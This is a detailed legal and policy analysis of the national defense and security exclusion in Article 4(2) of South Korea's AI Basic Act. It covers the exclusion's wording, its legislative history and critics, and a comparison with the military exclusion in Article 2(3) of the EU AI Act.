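# The national defense and security exclusion in South Korea's AI Basic Act

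## What does the exclusion say, and which AI systems does it cover?

The AI Basic Act, formally the Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust, is South Korea's general law on artificial intelligence. The National Assembly passed it on 26 December 2024, merging 19 bills, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 4(2) excludes AI that serves only national defense or national security, and leaves it to a presidential decree, the Enforcement Decree, to define which AI that is. The National Intelligence Service (NIS), the country's main intelligence agency, asked for this exclusion, according to *Research on AI Policy and Issues in key Areas in South Korea* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a report by two Korean digital-rights groups.

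Most of the Act promotes industry. In the table of contents published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026), Articles 13 to 26 cover support for such areas as research, training data, start-ups and data centers. Amendments made before the Act took effect added three more articles of this kind. Articles 27 to 36 cover ethics and trust, and only some of them impose obligations.

IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, an analysis from the privacy profession's main association, sets out three tracks in the binding part of the Act. The first, transparency, requires companies that offer generative AI or high-impact AI to tell users in advance that AI is in use, and to label what generative AI produces. The second requires developers of the largest models to identify, assess and reduce risks. The Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT), which administers the Act, set the threshold for these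 models at 10²⁶ floating-point operations of training, ten times the figure in the EU AI Act. Computing power may not be enough by itself, because the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a briefing for American exporters, also lists state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights among the criteria.

The third track, high-impact AI, has the heaviest duties. It covers AI in listed fields, such as health care, nuclear safety or hiring, that may seriously affect life, safety or fundamental rights. Its suppliers need a risk management plan, a way to explain results, safeguards for users and a named human supervisor, and must keep the paperwork for five years.

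Enforcement is mild. MSIT can investigate a suspected breach and order the company to stop or correct it. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about 20,000 US dollars, and Chang and colleagues point out that a company that breaches the high-impact duties can be fined only if it ignores an order. During a grace period of at least a year from January 2026, MSIT is generally postponing investigations and fines unless there has been serious harm, such as deaths or human rights violations.

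### The purpose test and the decree test

Under Article 4(2), the Act does not apply to AI that is developed or used for national defense or national security purposes and is specified by presidential decree. Yang (양, 2025) quotes the provision in Korean in *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계*, an article on the Act's limits in the field of social security.

The exclusion therefore covers a system only if its purpose is defense or security and it is of a kind that the Enforcement Decree specifies. The government could not exempt a tax-fraud detector by adding it to the decree, because its purpose is neither defense nor security. A weapons system would stay under the Act if the decree's wording failed to cover it.

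The purpose test is stricter if the clause includes the word "solely". The Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) summarizes the draft decree in a press release, *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), where it describes the clause as covering AI "used solely for national defense or national security purposes". The English summary by NYCU, a university in Taiwan, has "developed or used solely", but the Korean sentence as Yang quotes it contains no word for "solely". Dual-use AI, which serves both civilian and military or security purposes, fails the test if "solely" is included, whereas without that word a supplier could argue that defense need only be one purpose among several. MSIT's version deserves more weight than a quotation in an article about welfare because MSIT prepared the decree and enforces the Act. The rest of this analysis therefore treats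 "solely" as part of the rule.

The other uncertainty is whether an AI system must be both developed and used for defense or security, or whether one of the two is enough. The Korean text joins "developed" and "used" with a middle dot (개발·이용), which can mean "and" or "or", and the grammar does not show which is meant. NYCU translates it as "or", while MSIT's summary mentions only use.

If the dot means "and", the Act excludes a system only if it was built solely for defense or security and everyone who uses it does so solely for those purposes. A civilian product that the army buys never qualifies, and an army product stops qualifying once a civilian agency starts to use it. If the dot means "or", meeting either condition is enough. A civilian product qualifies wherever the military is its only user, and a product of military origin qualifies permanently, whoever uses it later.

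Taken literally, the "or" reading would exclude from the Act a crowd-monitoring system that a contractor built for army bases and then sold to shopping malls, because its development was purely military. The legislature seems unlikely to have intended this. Both the "and" reading and a reading based only on present use, which is how MSIT's summary describes the exclusion, avoid the problem. But the strongest evidence a court has for choosing among these readings is the dot and the word "solely".

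### Article 2 of the Enforcement Decree

MSIT published the draft decree on 12 November 2025 and took comments until 22 December. The President signed the final version, Presidential Decree No. 36053, on 21 January 2026, one day before the Act took effect, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* (2026).

Article 2 of the draft dealt with the exclusion. MSIT's summary describes the article in one sentence, which says that the decree specifies the scope of national defense and national security tasks, and adds a note that the EU AI Act has a similar exclusion. The summary does not list the tasks or name any agency, any official who decides whether a given system qualifies, or any body that reviews the decision. The reach of the exclusion depends on these points, and the summary does not show what Article 2 as signed provides on them.

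The Act leaves the decree to specify AI, but the draft, as MSIT describes it, specified tasks, so whether a system is excluded seems to depend on the job it does, not the type of technology it uses. If the list describes functions, such as military operations or counter-espionage, then a system qualifies by what it does, and a private contractor or police unit that performs the function could benefit. If the list covers the tasks of named bodies, such as the armed forces or the NIS, then coverage depends mainly on who operates the system, and the exclusion extends to whatever other statutes let those bodies do. Payroll software at the defense ministry would probably qualify only under the second kind of list, because payroll is hardly a defense function but is certainly part of what the ministry does.

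A company that is unsure whether its product counts as high-impact AI can ask MSIT, which has 30 days to answer and may extend that once by another 30. The summary describes no such procedure for the exclusion. Presumably the supplier or the agency first decides for itself whether the exclusion applies, and the question comes up only if MSIT opens an investigation and is told that the Act does not apply. MSIT would then have to assess a claim about a classified system, probably with little access to the evidence. Investigations will seldom reach that stage during the grace period.

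The decree handles other specialized fields differently. Medical AI stays under the Act, and a manufacturer that meets its duties under the Digital Medical Products Act counts as having met the matching duties under the AI Basic Act. The draft applies the same rule generally to identical or similar measures under other laws. Defense and security AI could have had the same treatment, but Article 4(2) excludes it from the Act whether or not another law covers it. A bill for a separate defense AI law reached the National Assembly only on 27 January 2026, five days after the Act took effect.

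### What the exclusion removes in practice

As written, Article 4(2) exempts these systems from the whole Act, not just the chapter on duties. A purely military system therefore has no claim to support under the Act's promotional articles, though the state can still fund it from the defense budget. The general principles in Article 3 do not apply either, including the right of people affected by an AI system to a clear and meaningful explanation of the main reasons for its decisions, so far as that is technically and reasonably possible. The right to report violations to MSIT and MSIT's power to investigate them also do not apply.

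The practical loss is smaller because the duties fall on AI business operators and apply when they provide AI to someone. Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 시행과 그 시사점* (2026), a law firm's note on the Act, divides these operators into businesses that develop AI and businesses that use it in what they offer to others. An army unit that buys an image-recognition program and runs it on its own computers is a customer and doesn't provide AI to anyone. Even without the exclusion, it would not have had to write a risk management plan or keep records. Its supplier would have had those duties if the program was of a regulated kind.

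Agencies that build their own tools are harder to classify. An intelligence service that writes AI software for its own analysts has developed AI, but it is doubtful whether giving the software to its own staff counts as providing it. IAPP finds that the Act gives little detail about which entities in the supply chain each requirement covers. The draft decree partly answers the question for the transparency duties by waiving them where AI is used only for internal business purposes. That waiver would cover much of the desk work that soldiers and intelligence officers do with AI anyway.

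The list of high-impact fields further limits what the exclusion removes. The translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), lists ten specific fields and an eleventh entry for others that a presidential decree may add. Neither defense nor intelligence is among the ten. A weapon can affect human life, but it meets the definition only if it also operates in a listed field. Even without the exclusion, then, the high-impact duties would not have applied to most battlefield AI unless the government chose to add it by decree.

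The exclusion matters most where security work overlaps with a listed field. The two most relevant entries are the analysis of biometric information, such as faces, fingerprints and irises, for criminal investigation or arrest, and decision-making by state bodies that affects the public, such as checking qualifications. A face-matching system that helps detectives find a robbery suspect is clearly high-impact AI. A counter-espionage unit might use the same system for criminal investigation, if it wants to arrest a spy, or for national security work, if it wants to watch one. In practice, the criminal investigation often grows out of the security work. Applying the exclusion here would remove duties the supplier would otherwise have, and the people whose faces the system scans would lose the right to complain to MSIT.

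### Three hypothetical cases

The first example is a targeting model that a contractor builds only for the army. It passes the purpose test on every reading, since its development and use are both purely military. It very probably passes the decree test too, because it would be strange for a list of defense tasks to omit combat, although MSIT's summary does not confirm that combat is included. Passing both tests would put the model outside the Act. For the contractor, the exclusion mainly removes MSIT's power to ask questions, because the model would probably have few duties under the Act anyway. Targeting is not a high-impact field, a specialized vision model is unlikely to need 10²⁶ operations of training, and a system that classifies objects in images is not generative. If the contractor adapted the model to find lost hikers, for example, and sold that version to the fire service, the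 rescue version would fail the purpose test on both the "and" reading and MSIT's. The army version would then stay excluded only if the law treats the two as separate systems.

The second case, a general language model that a Korean company sells to banks, schools and the armed forces, raises that problem. Most of the model's customers are civilians, and it wasn't developed solely for defense, so as a product it fails the purpose test and stays under the Act. The company must give notice and label outputs, and if the model is large enough, the safety duties apply too. If a customer uses it in a high-impact field, the duties for high-impact AI can also apply. Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* explains that one system can fall under both regimes. Unlike the EU AI Act, the Korean Act has no express rule for mixed uses of this kind, only the word "solely" in Article 4(2).

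The company might still argue that the exclusion covers the copy on the military's closed network, because only soldiers use it. That argument fails on the "and" reading, because the development was civilian. It could succeed on the "or" reading or on MSIT's, if the exclusion can apply to a single copy. The Act's definitions do little to settle whether it can. The Act defines "artificial intelligence" as the electronic implementation of human intellectual abilities. It defines "AI system" separately and treats high-impact AI as a category of systems. Article 4(2) uses the broader term, "artificial intelligence", which could mean the model, one installation of it, or the finished product around it.

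The answer would make little financial difference to the company. The safety duties arise from training the model, so the company owes them for its civilian business whether or not the exclusion covers the military copy. The transparency duties largely do not apply to internal use. But if the company trained a special edition on military data for the army alone, it would have a better claim that the edition was developed for defense. That would give it a reason to keep its military and civilian products separate, though it would still have duties for the underlying model.

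In the third case, an intelligence agency has a tool that picks out individuals in camera footage by face and gait. The agency commissioned it for counter-espionage and uses it only for that, but later passes it to the police, who use it to find burglars. Before the transfer, the tool passes the purpose test, and it passes the decree test if counter-espionage is among the tasks in Article 2. On the "and" reading, and on MSIT's, the exclusion ends when the police begin to use the tool for ordinary crime. The tool then becomes high-impact AI, because biometric analysis for criminal investigation is on the list. On the "or" reading, the tool stays outside the Act permanently because of where it came from. The police could then avoid the biometric entry by getting their software from the intelligence service instead of the market, which is a strong reason to reject that reading.

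If the police instead used the tool against terrorism, whether the exclusion applied would depend on whether Article 2 lists functions or the tasks of particular agencies. Even where the exclusion clearly no longer applies, it may be unclear who must carry out the Act's duties. The police are only users. The contractor that built the tool may have finished its work years earlier, under a contract to which the Act did not apply. The intelligence agency did provide the tool to another body, but it would count as an AI business operator only if giving software to another agency is business in the Act's sense. If it is not, the tool could be high-impact AI and fully subject to the Act, but nobody would have a duty to write its risk management plan.

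## Why was the exclusion added, and what do its critics object to?

### How the clause entered the bill

The exclusion seems to have entered the Act late, when the National Assembly's science and ICT committee merged the 19 bills in November 2024. By Shin & Kim's count, five came from the ruling People Power Party, twelve from the opposition and two from members of both sides.

On 31 October 2024, four civil society groups submitted a joint opinion, *인공지능 법안에 대한 시민사회 의견서* (2024), on the eleven bills then pending. It compares the bills topic by topic, from definitions to penalties, and mentions no defense exclusion in any of them. The groups wanted military and intelligence AI to be covered, and their list of high-risk fields missing from the bills includes AI that the military or intelligence agencies use for espionage, counter-espionage and operating weapons. They would hardly have overlooked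 a clause excluding all such systems from the law, so the eleven bills probably had none. The opinion does not cover the other eight bills, and the clause could have originated in one of them.

Two of the four groups, Jinbonet and the Institute for Digital Rights, later published the report by Chang and colleagues, which states that the committee added the exclusion in its merged text. The October opinion fits that account. The report also says that the NIS asked for the clause, but no committee minutes or NIS statement have surfaced that confirm or contradict this. The claim is plausible, since the two groups had followed the bill closely and the NIS had an obvious interest in the clause, but the groups were also campaigning against the clause, which they call "toxic". Agencies often comment on bills that affect them, so a request would not be improper in itself, and it matters more whether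 the committee questioned it.

The committee spent little time on the text. It held a public hearing on 24 September, where experts debated whether the law should put promotion or regulation first (The Korea Times, *First public hearing on AI law held in National Assembly*, 2024). Chang and colleagues count only two meetings of the review subcommittee before the committee passed the merged bill. On 26 November, when the details of the text were still not public, Choonsik Yoo reported in *South Korea's basic law on AI moves closer to final approval* (2024) that the vote was unanimous. Outsiders therefore had little chance to comment on the exclusion before the committee approved it.

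On 3 December, civil society groups submitted their own draft law as a petition through the Democratic Party lawmaker Kim Nam-geun. The same day, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law. He soon withdrew it, and the Assembly voted to impeach him on 14 December. The committee had agreed to exempt the military and the intelligence service at least a week before the declaration, and the bill kept its support through the crisis. Choi's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* describes the final vote as overwhelmingly bipartisan. One lawmaker attacked the exclusion in committee nine days before that vote, so APC, an international network that supported the Jinbonet research, is not quite right that only civil society organizations were critical.

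### The exchange of 17 December 2024

The Legislation and Judiciary Committee, which reviews other committees' bills before the full Assembly votes, took up the AI bill two weeks after the martial law declaration. Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee* reports what committee members said.

Kim Yong-min of the Democratic Party objected that defining the exclusion by Presidential Decree "means broadly excluding everything." Kim said someone had tracked lawmakers' locations during the "recent insurrection" and asked whether AI could not be used for the same purpose under this clause. Kim also asked whether the government had considered any other safeguard against this.

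Yoo Sang-im, the Minister of Science and ICT, answered that the Act should go ahead as a basic law and that defense could have new legislation "if necessary". Kim proposed treating defense AI as high-impact AI, which would have kept it in the Act and given its suppliers the heaviest duties. Yoo repeated that later bills should cover anything that needed its own law. The committee approved the bill that morning with the exclusion in it.

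In the newspaper's account, Yoo never answered the question about tracking. The Act could have done little about it, with or without the exclusion, because it prohibits no uses of AI, its duties fall on suppliers, and location tracking is not in itself a high-impact field. Without the exclusion, if soldiers had used face recognition to find and arrest lawmakers, the entry for biometric analysis in criminal investigation or arrest might have applied, and the supplier would have had to keep records. Those records could help a court or parliamentary inquiry afterward, but they would not have stopped the soldiers that night. A minister appointed by the president would also have held the power to investigate.

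Park Jun-tae of the People Power Party objected instead to Article 40, which gives MSIT its power to investigate, because it was in the merged bill but not in the original bills. Park said that adding content this way was not a desirable way to legislate. If Chang and colleagues are right about the origin of Article 4(2), the same complaint applies there too, but the newspaper does not report anyone making it.

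### The case for the exclusion

Korean officials said the exclusion reflects a division of work between statutes. According to Yoo, a basic law sets the general framework and leaves special fields to later laws. Chang and colleagues report that the government and the Assembly took the same position. MSIT's summary of the draft decree adds that the EU has a similar exclusion. None of this explains why defense and security AI should be exempt from the general rules until special ones exist. The Act still covers AI in health care and nuclear safety, although both fields have detailed statutes of their own.

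Secrecy, operational need, and a civilian ministry's limited competence over weapons are better general arguments for a military exclusion. None of them appears in Yoo's reported answers or MSIT's summary, so they cannot count as the government's stated reasons.

Secrecy is the most convincing reason for the exclusion. Under the draft decree, as the Stimson Center describes it, businesses that use high-impact AI must post on their websites their risk mitigation plans, their measures for protecting users, and the contact details of the people who supervise the system. If the system were a face-matching tool used in counter-espionage, a foreign intelligence service would learn what the agency has and whom to approach. An MSIT investigation could also bring classified documents into a ministry that has no reason to hold them. But secrecy is a reason to drop the duty to publish, or to let only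 cleared inspectors see the files. The agency could still keep an internal risk plan and have a person supervise the system without revealing anything to an enemy.

The argument from operational need is weaker, because little in the Act would slow military operations. The Act does not require a license before a system goes into use, and asking MSIT whether a product counts as high-impact AI is optional. The right to an explanation is a more serious problem, because a security service that had to tell people why its software flagged them would reveal the operation. But the right is limited to what is reasonable, and a court could easily find it unreasonable to explain an ongoing counter-espionage case to its target.

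MSIT's officials are not the obvious people to judge whether a targeting system can tell soldiers from civilians. The critics partly agree. In their October opinion, the four groups wrote that the ministry leaned toward promoting industry and showed neither expertise nor interest in safety and human rights, and they asked for an independent regulator. That criticism is hard to reconcile with wanting MSIT to supervise the NIS. But doubts about MSIT's competence only support giving the job to another body, such as an inspector with security clearance or a parliamentary committee, whereas Article 4(2) gives it to nobody.

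### The objections and the replies to them

Criticism of the exclusion itself is scarce. The fullest version, in Chang and colleagues' February 2025 report, is only a few sentences long. A January 2025 column in Asia Business Daily, *AI Basic Act... Time to Move Beyond Regulation*, makes nearly the opposite complaint, that the Act has exceptions for the state and the defense industry but none for companies' research and development, which EU law exempts until a product reaches the market.

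The better-known criticism concerns other parts of the Act. According to the Stimson Center, South Korea's National Human Rights Commission warned that the unclear decree would probably lead to gaps and loopholes. This warning could apply to the decree's article on the exclusion, but as reported it is general. In August 2023, the Commission recommended that the Assembly change an earlier bill by dropping the principle of permitting AI first and regulating it later, and by providing for human rights impact assessments.

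Civil society's criticism of the draft decree was also broad. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash* (2025) records complaints that the regulation was "virtually non-existent" and the definition of high-risk AI too narrow. In January 2026, 17 organizations criticized the government's draft AI action plan for neglecting risks and corporate accountability, according to MLex's *South Korea civil society submits comments on AI action plan* (2026). An interview in Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI Governance and Information Rights. (Part 1)* (June 2026) includes the complaint that the legislature shut out civil society and did not consult the Commission.

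None of this is opposition to Article 4(2), but one general critique affects the argument about it. In *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, Min argues that the decree leaves the Act largely symbolic and that real oversight of AI will have to come from the Personal Information Protection Act. If Min is right, the public doesn't lose much when the military is exempted from the AI Basic Act, and how far data protection law covers the same agencies matters more.

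Kim Yong-min objects that the President, who issues the decree, can define which of the executive's own systems are exempt from the Act, without a vote in the Assembly. The President also commands the armed forces and has direct authority over the NIS. Defenders can reply that a decree cannot go beyond its parent statute. The purpose test in Article 4(2) still applies, and Article 75 of the constitution allows an Act to delegate matters to a decree only within a specifically defined scope, so "everything" was an exaggeration. But "national security" is a loose term, and a court can correct an overbroad decree only if someone brings a case, which is unlikely when the people affected do not know that the system exists.

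The Assembly could have avoided much of this by naming the excluded tasks in the Act, such as combat operations and counter-espionage, and leaving only details to the decree. The four groups had asked for similar drafting in October for a bill by the lawmaker Kwon Chil-seung. That bill would have banned certain types of AI but left the decree to specify which, while the statute itself granted broad exceptions. The groups wanted the statute to name the banned types and to limit the exceptions to what each ban required.

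Chang and colleagues also object to the agencies that benefit, citing the NIS's long history of human rights violations and political interference, and the military's part in martial law. A 2022 dispute over a cybersecurity bill suggests how the NIS might respond. Critics said the bill would revive the agency's collection of domestic information. Asia Business Daily's *NIS Responds to 'Cybersecurity Law Concerns' as "Baseless Claims of Civilian Surveillance"* quotes the agency calling that claim "completely unfounded legally". The NIS argued that the bill covered only limited information about cyberattacks by actors such as state-backed hackers, North Korea, foreigners and "domestic individuals connected to them".

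Article 4(2) covers only AI with a defense or security purpose, but critics worry that an agency with this record will call a political task a security task. This could easily happen under the 2022 definition, because someone has to decide which Koreans are "connected" to a foreign hacker, and that person would probably work for the agency.

A better reply is that the exclusion gives the agencies no new powers. A law that forbids the NIS to spy on politicians also forbids it to do so with AI. This narrows the objection a good deal, to the loss of records, a way to complain and an outside investigator, which are usually how secret abuse comes to light. The objection is therefore strongest for surveillance tools. It is fairly weak for weapons, which have little to do with the NIS's history of political interference.

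The complaint about timing has held up best. In February 2025, Chang and colleagues wrote that it was uncertain when the promised separate law would come, and the Act took effect in January 2026 without one. Yoo had promised new legislation only if it proved necessary, and nearly two years later it was still only planned. On 6 November 2026, the National AI Strategy Committee, the presidential body that coordinates AI policy, decided to amend existing laws before writing new ones. It made an exception for defense and security, where the government will pursue separate legislation because the AI Basic Act excludes them, according to Kim Dong-won (김, 2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*.

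Defenders of the exclusion could argue that the gap has done little harm so far, because the Act would have imposed few duties on most battlefield AI and the grace period has suspended most enforcement anyway. That argument is reasonable for targeting models but weak for biometric tools. It also doesn't explain why the exclusion had to start before a defense AI law was in force, since the Assembly could have made Article 4(2) take effect on the same day as that law.

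### Testing the critics' alternative against Article 5

Chang and colleagues suggest that the Act could have covered defense and national security AI and still allowed special laws for these fields where necessary. Article 5, on the Act's relationship to other laws, already provides for this. Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party explained at the 17 December meeting that special provisions in other laws take precedence over the Act.

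An official from the culture ministry wanted the Act to require disclosure of the list of data used to train generative AI. Kim Hyun answered that Article 5 made this addition unnecessary because other laws could deal with copyright. Later that morning, the same committee approved a separate clause for defense, although other laws could have dealt with that too.

Without Article 4(2), the Act would have applied to defense AI from 22 January 2026. If the Assembly later passed a defense AI law, that law's rules would have replaced the Act's on the points they regulated, and the Act would have continued to apply to the rest unless the Assembly chose to exempt defense AI entirely. Under the exclusion, the Act does not fill gaps in a later defense law. If the Act had covered their systems, the defense ministry and the NIS would also have had a reason to press for their own law quickly, but the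 exclusion allows them to wait.

However, the alternative would have caused a problem until the National Assembly passed a special law. Under Article 5, the Act gives way to other laws, which presumably do not include the military's internal directives. In the meantime, the duty to publish and MSIT's power to investigate would formally have applied to any classified system that counted as high-impact AI. The secrecy laws might have counted as special provisions on disclosure, but a court would have had to decide whether laws that never mention AI can override the AI Basic Act. A short exemption for classified information would have solved this problem.

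Just applying the Act to defense AI would have achieved less than the critics imply, because most battlefield AI falls outside the high-impact fields. For the high-impact rules to apply to a targeting model, the Assembly would also have had to accept Kim Yong-min's proposal to treat defense AI as high-impact. Even then, the rules might not have applied to software that the army or the NIS wrote for its own staff.

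Even so, Article 5 weakens the reason Yoo gave. Under that article, a later defense law would have prevailed over the Act with or without the exclusion, so the Assembly did not need Article 4(2) to allow for one. The clause's added effect is to exempt defense and security AI from the Act in the meantime, and the only argument the government has offered for that is the example of the EU.

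## How does it compare with the EU AI Act's military exclusion?

Both laws exempt AI that serves only defense or security, but the EU exemption comes with rules for systems that serve both exempt and non-exempt purposes or change from one to the other. It also rests partly on a limit to the EU's powers that has no Korean counterpart. In one line of its November 2025 summary of the draft decree, the Ministry of Science and ICT points out that the EU AI Act also excludes purposes "such as national security". NYCU also calls the two exemptions similar.

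### How the EU exclusion works

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, excludes AI systems to the extent that they are placed on the market, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or ...". The exclusion covers public and private bodies alike, so a contractor that runs a surveillance system for an intelligence agency is as exempt as the agency. "Exclusively" matches the "solely" in MSIT's account of the Korean clause, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act* also describes that clause as limited to AI used solely for defense and security.

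The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain the three acts. Placing a system on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time in the course of business. Putting it into service means supplying it for its first use, or starting to use a system that one has built. Use covers any deployment after that.

Because the word "or" joins these acts, a literal reader could argue that a system sold only to the army stays exempt after the police take it over, since the sale was purely military. The "or" reading of the Korean clause creates the same problem. Recital 24 of the EU Act rules this argument out. The EU Act applies if anyone uses a military or security system, even temporarily, for another purpose, such as a civilian, humanitarian, law enforcement or public security purpose. The body that puts the system to its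 new use must ensure it complies and, according to the Commission, must check this beforehand.

If a system is intended from the start for both excluded and non-excluded purposes, its provider must comply with the Act. The Commission gives the example of a company that offers remote biometric identification (recognizing people at a distance by features such as their faces) for both law enforcement and national security. The company must comply, but a security agency's use of the system for intelligence work is exempt. Similarly, when an army buys an ordinary civilian product, the army's use is exempt but the seller's duties continue.

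These rules would settle two of the hypothetical cases that the Korean text leaves open. The company that sells a language model to banks, schools and the armed forces would have to comply as a provider, but the EU Act would not cover the army's use of its copy on a closed network. When the police took over the intelligence agency's gait-recognition tool to find burglars, the EU Act would apply and the police would be responsible for compliance, whereas under the Korean Act perhaps nobody would be. The European police might still find compliance difficult, because they would need technical records that the contractor never had to keep.

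Article 2(3) also exempts AI systems outside the EU when their output is used in the EU only for defense or security. For example, a company outside the EU could run its own model on satellite images and sell the results to a European army. Article 4(2) of the Korean Act has no such provision, although according to NYCU the Act covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. The result would probably be the same, because the Korean exclusion applies to the AI wherever it runs.

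Much of this clarity comes from a recital, which guides interpretation but cannot override the articles, and from the Commission's guidelines, which are non-binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, can settle what Article 2(3) means.

The wording of Article 2(3) has not changed since 2024. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the main revision of the EU Act so far, replaces paragraphs 2 and 7 of Article 2 and adds a paragraph 13, none of which concerns defense or security. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the revision took effect on 27 July 2026 and postpones the obligations for high-risk systems. The exclusion therefore matters most, for now, for practices the EU Act prohibits outright. One of these, banned since February 2025, is building face-recognition databases by scraping images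 indiscriminately from the internet. An intelligence agency that did this purely for national security would not breach the EU Act.

### Which of the EU's reasons carry over to South Korea?

Recital 24 bases the exclusion first on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. The EU has only the powers its members have given it, and the AI Act rests mainly on the power to regulate the internal market. The exclusion leaves security to national parliaments, which can pass stricter rules. EDRi's *The AI Act isn't enough* (2025) reports that the Slovenian civil society group Danes je nov dan has published proposals for such safeguards.

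This reason does not apply to South Korea, a unitary state whose National Assembly can legislate on defense and intelligence as freely as on health care. By excluding them from the AI Basic Act, the Assembly left their regulation to its own later legislation rather than to another legislature.

For military and defense AI, the recital adds that public international law is the more appropriate framework, particularly for the use of lethal force. That argument does apply to South Korea, because the Geneva Conventions bind it as well as the EU's members. International humanitarian law requires armed forces to distinguish combatants from civilians, which matters more for a targeting system than a duty to label its output. But an army can obey the laws of war and also keep a risk management plan, so the argument is a better reason to give military AI special rules than to exempt it from general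 ones.

That argument also covers only the defense half of the Korean clause. The recital doesn't extend it to national security, and the laws of war have little bearing on an intelligence agency that watches its own citizens in peacetime. For security work, the recital cites operational needs and the specific national rules that apply. Operational needs are much the same in South Korea as in the EU, but the appeal to national rules works only if South Korea has suitable ones.

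MSIT's reference to the EU therefore gives some support for exempting combat systems, but much less for exempting the NIS's surveillance tools. Even for combat systems, the European precedent doesn't explain why the Assembly let the President decide the exclusion's scope.

### The two clauses side by side

The main differences are in how each law treats the borderline cases and who decides them.

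| | EU AI Act, Article 2(3) | AI Basic Act, Article 4(2) |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the scope | The EU legislature, subject to the Court of Justice | The National Assembly in outline; the President in detail, by decree |
| Purpose test | "Exclusively" | "Solely", in MSIT's summary |
| Excluded system put to another use | The Act applies, and the new user must ensure compliance | No express rule |
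| System supplied for both kinds of purpose | The provider must comply; military and security use stays exempt | No express rule, but "solely" implies that the Act applies |
| Police work | Inside the Act | No express rule |

The EU also has a definition of national security, but it comes from the Court of Justice rather than the Act. In *La Quadrature du Net*, a 2020 ruling on laws that required telecoms companies to retain their customers' data, the Court defined national security as protecting the state's essential functions and society's fundamental interests. This includes preventing and punishing activities, such as terrorism, that could seriously destabilize a country. The Commission notes that the Court has excluded road safety and the administration of justice from the term. Member states may define their essential security interests, but they cannot escape EU law merely by invoking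 them.

A Korean decree that named specific tasks would give suppliers a more predictable rule than the EU's broad phrase. Gaps in the Korean clause could also usefully limit the exclusion. The EU clause lists "military" and "defence" purposes separately, and ECNL (2022), a paper by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, infers from the EU treaties that the two can differ. The Korean clause mentions only national defense and national security. A Korean naval unit that protects merchant ships off Africa is doing military work, but the decree would determine whether that counts as national defense.

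The EU explicitly distinguishes national security from policing. The Commission considers the Act applicable whenever police use AI to investigate crime or guard against threats to public security. It takes the same view of AI use by EU bodies such as Europol, which supports national police forces, and the border agency Frontex.

National security is hard to separate from public security in practice. *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Vogiatzoglou, 2024) points out that EU law defines the two in very similar terms. For the EU Court of Justice, a threat to national security is more serious and is present or foreseeable, whereas public security faces a general and permanent risk of disturbance. A company selling a system cannot know which kind of threat its customer will use it against. Even so, a European police force that claimed the exemption would have to argue against recital 24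 of the EU Act, while Article 4(2) of the Korean Act contains no such rule.

European agencies also remain subject to more law from outside their own countries. EU data protection law has its own exemption for national security, but Vogiatzoglou argues that the Court's rulings limit it to purely governmental activity. If an intelligence agency's AI uses data that an internet provider or the police first collected, data protection law and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights still apply. The European Convention on Human Rights also applies, and it has no general exclusion for national security. South Korea has its own constitution and data protection statute, but no regional human rights court can review its security agencies.

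The EU exclusion removes more restrictions than the Korean one. The EU Act bans certain practices and treats a public authority that builds AI for its own use as a provider, so without Article 2(3), an intelligence service that wrote its own software could have had substantial duties. The Korean Act bans no AI practices and, even without its exclusion, might not have applied to such a service. If the Assembly had copied the EU clause word for word, defense and security agencies would have gained little additional protection from the Act's duties, but the public would have known more clearly when those duties apply again.

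### European criticism and its relevance to South Korea

Vogiatzoglou mainly objects that Article 2(3) arguably contradicts *La Quadrature du Net*, where the Court held that the security exemption covers only what the state does itself. EU law applies when a government makes private companies take part in an area that EU law regulates. Article 2(3) also exempts private bodies. Vogiatzoglou notes that member states had sought almost the same wording in 2021 for a proposed regulation on electronic privacy. Since the Court's case law ranks above an ordinary regulation in Vogiatzoglou's analysis, a future judgment could narrow the exclusion.

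The argument is plausible but far from certain to succeed. The ruling concerned companies to which EU privacy rules already applied, whereas Article 2(3) defines the scope of new rules. A court could accept that the legislature chose not to regulate private security contractors' AI. *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability* (Prabu and Wisniak, 2026) calls for courts to apply this case law strictly, but treats it as an open question whether rulings about electronic communications extend to AI. The argument has no direct Korean equivalent, because the National Assembly is not subject to a higher legal order like the EU treaties. The nearest limit is the constitutional rule on delegating power to the President.

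The loophole warnings are more relevant. Prabu and Wisniak worry that a government can avoid the Act's safeguards by classifying an ordinary system as a security tool. Their employer, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, warned of a "huge regulatory gap" in EDRi's *Potential loopholes in the AI Act could allow use of intrusive tech* (2023), before the EU text was final.

Their best evidence comes from welfare programs. In 2018, the Spanish group Civio asked for the source code of BOSCO, a system that decides who receives help with electricity bills. The government refused, citing national security. In 2025, Spain's Supreme Court rejected that justification and ordered the government to provide access. Serbia, which is not an EU member, gave the same reason for withholding a social benefits algorithm from its equality commissioner. Both disputes concerned access to information and neither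 involved Article 2(3), but they show governments citing national security to withhold information about systems that have very little to do with it.

Other examples from Prabu and Wisniak are weaker. Hungary used facial recognition against protesters after criminalizing participation in Pride events, but it had not invoked the security exemption. France justified AI cameras at the 2024 Olympics on grounds of public security, which recital 24 keeps within the Act's scope. Both cases show what a government might try to exempt, but neither is an example of a government using the exemption.

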